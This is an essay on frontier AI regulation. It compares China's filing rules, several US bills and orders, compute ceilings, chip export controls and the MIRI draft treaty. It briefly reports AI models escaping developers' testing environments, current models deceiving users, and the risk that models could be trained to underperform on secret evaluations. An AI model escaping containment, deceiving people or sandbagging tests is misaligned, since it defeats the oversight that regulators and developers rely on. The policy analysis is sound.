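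China comes closer to requiring approval. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The rules do not apply to a company that develops and uses a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

The national technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, most of which concern a model's output, such as undermining state power, discrimination and revealing trade secrets. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones. Officials then test the model themselves and can refuse the filing. A company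 that builds a service on someone else's filed model follows a simpler procedure.

China shows that a government can examine hundreds of AI services before the public uses them. But its officials mostly check for political and social content, which a short conversation can reveal, so their experience is weak evidence of how well examiners could detect a model's ability to help make a weapon. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, sees China's veto over AI products as a warning. It argues that if companies needed White House approval before they could earn revenue from a model, the White House could demand concessions unrelated to safety.

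### American attempts at review

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme. The department could demand code, training data and weights. It could do so before a model was finished, because the bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run.

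The bill would forbid a company to deploy a model unless it was cooperating with the department, and would fine violators at least a million dollars a day. It doesn't set a safety standard that a model must meet, so the department might conclude that a model could help terrorists and still have no power under the bill to stop a cooperative developer from releasing it. The senators left that question for later by requiring the department to recommend a permanent system, which could include licences, within 360 days.

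President Trump chose a voluntary scheme. His order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, it could not have done so without an existing or new statute.

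Ten days later, on June 12, the government used export controls to forbid Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5. In practice, Bullock writes, this forced Anthropic to end all public access. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, Anthropic had launched the model three days earlier, and the two sides disagreed about how serious a flaw in its safeguards was. Bullock takes no position on whether the decision was wise, but criticises the government for improvising with powers designed for other purposes and giving the company no due process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after the model's release.

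The episode shows that a government can reverse a release within days if the model runs on its developer's servers. It also gave other companies a reason to cooperate. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reports that OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default.

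The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only.

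Keeping a test of hacking ability secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise train their models to do badly on it. But when the rules are secret too, outsiders cannot check whether a company has followed them or whether officials have treated its rivals the same way. The framework also does nothing about models whose weights are already public. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text explicitly rules out reading it as a restriction on open models after release.

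### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026, with four colleagues from both parties. One of those colleagues, Erin Houchin, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

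The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. It sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a covered model | Publish a report on each model by the time of its release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
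| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report on the risks of internal use every three months |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed evaluator for continuous assessment |

A developer may release a model the same day it publishes the report, and nobody has to approve the release. Large developers must register before they can even develop a covered model, but registering only requires them to name owners and contacts and pay a fee. The government cannot refuse registration on safety grounds.

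The bill's main innovation is to have the Commerce Department license private organisations to evaluate AI developers. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit an adequate plan for its assessments. A very large developer would have to give its evaluator access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and the evaluator would report to the company and the government at least every six months. The assessments would also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models.

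Bullock explains that licensing matters because auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit will otherwise compete to cause the least trouble. The FRONTIER Act gives evaluators a reason to be strict, since they can lose their licence if a model they assessed turns out to be inadequately protected. They can keep it if they identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to adopt.

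Evaluators would judge whether a company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Catastrophic risk means a material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, including those in which a model helps someone make weapons, carries out a cyberattack without human oversight or escapes its developer's control.

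The standard could be very permissive if an evaluator simply weighed expected benefits against expected costs. A model with benefits worth $10 billion would pass as long as the chance of it causing a $1 trillion catastrophe was below 1 percent. An evaluator might well demand a much wider margin, but the definition does not require one.

It is also unclear what happens when a company ignores its evaluator, a problem Bullock raised with the June draft. The July text requires a company to answer recommendations within 14 days and sets fines of up to a million dollars a day for violations such as refusing access. It does not list failure to carry out the recommendations as a violation, although later regulations might address this.

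The government's strongest power is the emergency order, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's release, internal use or development after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's definition of a developer includes a company that has only begun a training run above the threshold, so an order could probably halt a run in progress. The bill is therefore partly a restriction on development, but that part applies only after the Secretary has found a specific danger.

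An evaluator who discovers an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order, without warning the company if there is no time. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order lasts no more than 45 days, and until a final order is issued, courts can review it only on constitutional grounds. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations carry prison sentences of up to ten years.

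Orders extend to modified versions of a model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. This would stop a company from evading an order by making a lightly altered copy. But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It would not reach a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. Publishing weights counts as a substantial modification, so a developer would have to publish a new report before releasing the weights or at the same time.

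The triggers leave two gaps. First, the top two tiers require revenue as well as spending, so a company that spent $10 billion on a model and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would not need a safety framework, auditor or licensed evaluator, and the Secretary would have fewer ways to learn of a danger that justified an order. Second, officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if better training methods let companies build equally dangerous models with less computing.

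In August, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, which he cosponsors. He also wanted the committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

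### Anthropic's draft

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models (The American Bazaar, 2026). In October *Politico* published a confidential bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Like the June proposal, it would have outside evaluators assess developers, and it applies similar thresholds of harm. Evaluators would also have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

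The two bills differ on who may be an evaluator and who can stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify their own competence, and the department could never set standards for them. The department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that an order might do to the developer, users and the public.

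Hashim (2026) collected the objections to the draft in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Bullock repeated his warning about unlicensed auditors. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not direct the court to consider the harm from leaving a model available. He thought the draft would probably make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law. Hashim credited the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

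The company had an obvious reason to want a judge involved, because it had lost public access to Fable 5 in June without a hearing. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change, and suggested that future proposals would address some other problems.

A court can protect a company from a government that uses safety as a pretext, but if the court must rule before an order takes effect, the danger continues in the meantime. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order takes effect at once and the company can challenge it afterwards. If the model runs on its developer's servers, a mistaken order loses the developer a few weeks of sales, whereas a mistaken delay could allow a catastrophe. This favours acting first, provided that the order expires quickly and the government must publish its reasons. The case for acting first is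 stronger when a company is about to publish a model's weights, because a later ruling could not undo the release.

| Rule | Who examines the model | Who can stop it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer; the Commission can test it too | The Commission, after release |
| China's filing rules | The developer, then officials | Officials, before a public service opens |
| 2025 Senate bill | The Energy Department | The government, if the developer does not cooperate |
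| June 2026 order | Federal agencies | Nobody, under the order itself |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed evaluators, for the largest developers | The Secretary of Commerce, at any stage |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |

### Why rules on release may come too late

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues argued for three reasons that rules on deployment alone could not prevent the worst harms. One is that deployments are hard to find. Suppose training a model takes 100,000 chips and running one copy takes 16. The training run fills a large data centre for weeks, but the copy fits on two ordinary servers, among the many thousands that companies rent out every day.

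A developer can also lose control of the weights if a spy or dishonest employee copies them, or if the developer publishes them or shares them with a partner that has weaker security. If a regulator then refuses to approve the model, the refusal will stop only people who are willing to obey it.

Finally, a small deployment can do great harm. For most products, regulators can concentrate on the ones with millions of customers, because the damage grows with sales. But a group using a model to design a pathogen or attack a power grid would need only one copy. If a model could help with this, regulators would have to prevent almost every unauthorised deployment, and inspectors could not expect to find them all.

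The argument is strongest for models that few organisations can build and that could cause a catastrophe in the wrong hands, because a few training runs are much easier to monitor than every computer that might hold a copy. It is weaker for fraud, discrimination or bad medical advice, because these harms are mostly proportional to how many people use a model, and a regulator can correct them after the first cases. Limits on training might still fail, since states and companies might evade those too.

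### The case for regulating use

Opponents of rules on AI models would instead hold people responsible for what they do with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who do not share this view, say its appeal is that developers could experiment without burdensome licences and technical standards. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for it in more detail in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

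They mainly argue that harm depends on context, which a model often lacks. The same persuasive email could be part of an advertising campaign or an attempt to steal passwords. A model that refused to write it would fail honest customers, while a criminal could write it himself. An email provider has better evidence, because it can see the sender's address, the links and how many people received the message. A pre-release test of the model's writing would not include any of this evidence.

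They also doubt that governments can keep capabilities from spreading. As training becomes cheaper, more people can build a given model, so restrictions must cover more people to have the same effect. Once weights are public, restricting the original developer can't remove them from circulation. If only a few companies were allowed to build advanced models, society would also depend heavily on those companies, and a flaw in one model could affect everybody at once.

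Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm. A DNA supplier can stop a dangerous order by screening, whether the customer used an American model, a Chinese one or a textbook. A software company that fixes a flaw protects its users against every attacker who would have exploited it. Such defences do not require a regulator to predict which model will be dangerous.

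This case is strong where the user is a hospital, bank or employer that a regulator can identify and fine, and where society can survive the first mistakes. It is also strong for models that are already public, because no other kind of rule can affect them. It is weaker against people who intend to break the law anyway, especially if their first attack could kill thousands. If a model escapes from its developer's tests, there may be no user to hold responsible.

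Much of the disagreement is about timing. Resilience protects people only after somebody has built the defences, and a new model may find software flaws faster than companies can fix them. A review before release can give defenders a head start. Trump's June order aims to do this by giving selected partners early access to capable models. It names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that may need such tools. But the order does not delay a rival's model or one whose weights are already public, and a head start of a few weeks may be too short for a small hospital to replace equipment that its manufacturer no longer updates.

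## Limits on training runs, chips and research

Limits on training are meant to prevent dangerous models from being built, while rules on release and use apply to existing models. Limits on training can restrict the size of the training run, the chips a developer needs for it, or the research that lets developers achieve more with the same chips. Most such limits are still proposals, but the United States already controls which chips its rival China may buy.

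### Counting the operations in a training run

A developer can estimate the size of a run before starting it, from two numbers it has to choose anyway:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *T*.

Here *C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of weights in the model, and *T* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations for each weight and each token. Making a prediction takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to change the weights afterwards takes about four more.

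A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 in the California and New York laws. To reach 10^26, the same model would need about 42 trillion tokens. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, *N* counts only those weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

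The formula covers pre-training, but developers also do a lot of other computing. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, there is no agreed standard for what counts. Most published estimates include only the final pre-training run and leave out trial runs and fine-tuning. The EU counts all computing meant to improve the model before release, including the computing that generates artificial training data. If a company uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and artificial data, its total exceeds the EU's threshold, although pre-training alone does not.

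### Thresholds and ceilings

A compute threshold can either trigger duties or set a ceiling that forbids any larger training run. The thresholds in the European, Californian and New York laws and in the FRONTIER Act all trigger duties. So did the first threshold to take effect, in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked.

Setting a compute ceiling at the wrong level does more harm than misplacing a threshold that triggers duties. If such a threshold catches a harmless model, its developer loses some time on tests and paperwork, but a ceiling would prevent the model from being built. If a ceiling is too high, developers can legally build a dangerous model. The right level is hard to find. More compute reduces a model's average prediction error fairly smoothly, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains, but particular abilities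 can appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps mostly reflect how the tests are scored. Either way, regulators need to set a ceiling well below the amount of compute they fear would produce a dangerous model, and nobody knows what that amount is.

### Proposals to stop or cap training

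In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree quickly. It didn't say how to measure a system's power, and no leading developer paused.

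*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the summary of a March 2026 bill in Congress, quotes the letter in support of a ban on building new AI data centres. The ban would limit the supply of computing, but it would restrict harmless inference as much as training and leave training in existing data centres unrestricted.

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a more direct limit, a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). As part of the case for the bill,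 *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause work on models they could not make safe, and argues that none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep those promises.

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence unusually broadly. The word normally means AI far beyond human ability, but the bill includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Depending on how the department read "broad range", the ban might cover models already on sale. The bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, to modify their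 own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Current models sometimes deceive their users, so the reach of this provision would depend heavily on how strictly the department applied it.

Under a ban on a capability, a developer may learn that it has broken the law only when training is over. Submitting plans in advance helps, but nobody can reliably predict from a plan what a model will be able to do. The penalties could make this worse. They include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" for companies, which would give developers a reason to avoid any test that might reveal a forbidden ability, unless the department did the testing. The bill would give the department the access it needs for that. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*,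 reports that companies would have to open their data centres and digital systems to the secretary, who would also decide which AI counts as "advanced" and could adjust the threshold over time.

Wilkins found that the bill was gaining support after the Democrats' victories in November, but thought it unclear whether moderates would back it. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek an agreement, but the pause would take effect even without one.

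Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, have drafted an agreement of that kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their treaty would therefore start with the United States and China, each with a veto over major decisions, and press other countries to join.

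The draft treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would face no oversight. Models that existed before the treaty could stay in use, but nobody could give them more than 10^23 operations of further training. The treaty's technical body could authorise exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medicine.

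The ceiling is deliberately set below the size of training runs that companies already carry out. DeepSeek's V3 exceeded it threefold in 2024, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed it. Scher and colleagues compare this with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap existing ships.

The treaty also restricts chips, because anyone who could assemble a secret cluster could evade the limit on training. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. At full theoretical speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

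Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful technology and the American lead in AI, possibly for decades. They think this is worthwhile because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, and because nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. Readers who think the chance is far smaller, or who expect companies to solve the problem as they go, will find the sacrifice absurd. Scher and colleagues concede that governments are not yet willing to make it.

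Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, suggests much looser caps in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. He would limit the total computation that goes into any model's output to 10^27 operations, and the speed at which any model runs to 10^20 operations a second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100 chips. Companies would have to report totals of 10^25 operations or more. He would cap speed because a very fast system could do years of research in days, including research on better AI. Aguirre intends these caps as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and would rely on strict liability and licensing to control weaker systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a company that has just completed a run of 10^26 operations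 would reach Aguirre's limit on total computation in about 17 months.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Superintelligence; other advanced AI until rules exist | Permanently; until the department is ready |
| MIRI draft treaty | Training above 10^24 operations; research towards superintelligence | Until it is safe, possibly decades |
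| Aguirre's caps | More than 10^27 operations in total, or 10^20 a second | No fixed end; limits adjustable |

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings about the technology, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* in Claims Journal. If the nonprofits won, the order would bind only the defendants, and a judge would have to decide what counts as frontier development without a numerical threshold set by a legislature.

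### Chip controls as a limit on a rival

Export controls can restrict AI development in a country that has not agreed to any limits. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China the most capable AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The first version of the rule covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with one another quickly, because a large training run needs thousands of chips to work together. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections but nearly the same speed as the restricted H100. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China a year after the first rule, but by then Chinese companies had bought many of them, and DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048. But in December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter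 of the revenue.

Chinese companies could also use banned chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. A rule meant to end this took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported the same month, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

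The Moonshot estimate is a forecast from unnamed sources, but it fits other evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Yet Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders, so the controls have not stopped them. The evidence suggests that the controls have delayed them, but the length of the delay is uncertain because nobody can say how close they would be otherwise.

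Unlike a training limit, a chip control doesn't forbid a Chinese company to train anything, and it doesn't restrain American ones. It adds to *B*, the time a country would need to build a dangerous model, but it also gives that country a strong reason to make its own chips and to get more out of those it has. Both responses could weaken a later agreement. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that a handful of factories make almost all advanced AI chips, so tracking new chips would be fairly easy today. It would be much harder if production spread. Chips that have already been smuggled are also hard to track, because they may not appear in any sales or customs record.

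### How a fixed ceiling decays

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. They improve the design of the network, select better data and adjust the weights more efficiently. Suppose the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *k* each year. A ceiling *C* that stays the same will then allow, after *t* years, a model as capable as one that would need

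*C* × *k*^*t*

operations today. With *k* = 3, a ceiling of 10^24 allows today's 10^25 models after about two years and today's 10^26 models after 4.2 years, since 3^4.2 is about 100. The number on paper has not changed, but the rule permits what it was meant to forbid.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the same process in numbers of chips. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. The price of the same chip performance also falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Cheaper chips don't affect a ceiling on operations, but they allow more people to afford to approach it. Together the two trends cut the cost of a given capability almost fourfold each year.

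| *k* | Where the figure comes from | Time until a 10^24 ceiling allows today's 10^25 models | Time until it allows today's 10^26 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 | Rounded estimate for language models up to 2023 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | High end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
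| 60 | Highest estimate cited by Barnett | 7 months | 1.1 years |

The second row is based on a 2024 study of language models, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.83-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, then estimated how quickly developers were learning to do more with the same compute. Its estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

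Better algorithms may erode a low ceiling on training computation more slowly than the estimated rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the adoption of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of data. Both save much more computation in large runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a technique saves 10 percent at 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. If most progress is like this, a ceiling of 10^24 operations would deprive developers of some of the gains that would otherwise erode it, while a ceiling of 10^27 would get little of that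 protection.

Other evidence suggests that *k* is rising. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) discusses an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Progress at the company had roughly doubled in speed, and METR guessed that this was mostly because AI was doing more of the research. Growth in training compute had not accelerated. As a rough calculation, if compute grows fivefold a year and *k* is 3, a developer's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If progress doubles in speed, effective compute grows 15-fold twice in a year, or 225-fold. If compute still supplies only a factor of 5, *k* must be 45. This probably overstates the change, because it attributes the whole acceleration to more efficient training, but it shows that an estimate as high as 60 is no longer far-fetched.

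The most discussed recent figures come from OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any fine-tuning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of 13 of the models in that record, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. On the usual logarithmic scale, the average probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and 17 percent a year in the second.

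*k* cannot be calculated from these figures, because a larger run lowers the loss just as a better method does. The sudden change may also have an ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used much more computing at about the same time. On this view the steep decline is partly catching up and should slow down. Consistent with this, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. It also mentions that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text. A government would be unwise to set a ceiling that assumes either that the new rate will last or that it will not.

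### What a count of training operations misses

GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 despite the similar loss, and Mowshowitz concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from what it did after pretraining. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training software strengthens whatever led to good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Ho and colleagues' scale puts the two models 0.74 units apart, at a time when the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year. The later training, along with the extra time o3 spends on each problem, was therefore equivalent to about 16 months of progress.

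A limit that counts only pre-training would miss the capability added by reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. The MIRI draft counts both as training, so its ceiling covers them, but they can add more capability per operation than pre-training does. A rule must also specify whether compute from successive runs is added together. Otherwise a company could stop just below the ceiling, save the weights and resume training from them.

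Longer inference is harder to include. A model that works on a problem for an hour, or makes a thousand attempts and keeps the best, can do things it can't do in one quick answer. This doesn't change the weights, so a training ceiling does not apply. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which use longer inference. Barnett notes that if a model needs enormous amounts of inference to become dangerous, only large clusters can supply it, and a treaty would already be monitoring those. Aguirre's cap on operations per second also addresses longer inference, though his figure is high enough to permit almost any use of a single model today.

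A small model can also learn from a stronger one's outputs, which developers call distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger R1 model. The small model then solved 73 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it with extensive reinforcement learning instead. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, two passes through them would take about 3 × 10^21 operations, which is below the MIRI treaty's reporting threshold. That total excludes the operations used to train R1, although the small model depends on them. A ceiling therefore works best if it takes effect before anyone has trained a strong model that others can learn from.

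### Lowering the ceiling, testing capabilities and restricting research

The simplest response to decay is to divide the ceiling by *k* every year. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower the ceiling immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. With *k* = 3, a ceiling that starts at 10^24 must fall to 10^22 within 4.2 years to hold capability steady. A forbidden run would then take about a week on 16 H100s, and the treaty leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. Governments would have to track smaller and smaller groups of chips, eventually including home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable. Lowering the ceiling can hold capability steady for several years if *k* stays near 3, but for only about one year if *k* is 60.

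Capability tests would measure the danger directly. Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit based on what a model can do, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing at intervals during the run partly solves this, and their treaty allows its technical body to order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour. If a model fails a test at the end of the run, it already exists, and Barnett argues that a state could never prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

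*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes limiting pretraining loss, a measure between compute and capability. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better algorithms weaken a compute ceiling but not a limit on loss, because loss reflects the result of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply by Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but objects that loss ignores reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic's post also warns that companies held at a fixed loss would have reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and could use the wait to find better training methods. Mowshowitz points out that companies would also be hard to compare, because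 they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Pachocki's proposal would limit pretraining better than a compute ceiling, but everything after pretraining would need separate limits.

Restricting research would slow *k* directly. One reason to do it is the risk of a sudden jump. The 2024 study behind the figure of 3 a year estimated that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Under the MIRI draft, countries would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade the treaty, but would permit work on narrow applications. Barnett thinks governments would need a restriction of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. That seems right for a ceiling set at the current frontier. If the slower estimates of *k* are correct, a ceiling a hundred times lower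 could last for years without restricting research, provided that models just above the ceiling were not already dangerous.

Restricting research on training methods would hold back much harmless work, because a method that makes dangerous models cheaper to train usually does the same for harmless ones. In the United States, a ban on publishing such methods would also face a First Amendment challenge. Biologists could agree to avoid mirror bacteria because few of them would have had to give up existing work. A similar agreement on AI would be harder to reach because improving general-purpose models is the main business of some of the world's richest companies.

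Supporters reply that the rule would affect few people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, and Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. Both arguments depend on people doing the research. Once AI systems can do it, a laboratory could continue with hardly any researchers, and a limit on research would also have to cover what existing models are allowed to work on.

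## What inspectors can check in AI

Limits on training work only if someone can find out how a developer has used its chips. Governments currently rely mostly on companies' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that this was true of the EU's AI Act, Britain's voluntary testing scheme and the American reporting rules that President Trump revoked, and that none of them included an independent technical way to check how much computing a company had used.

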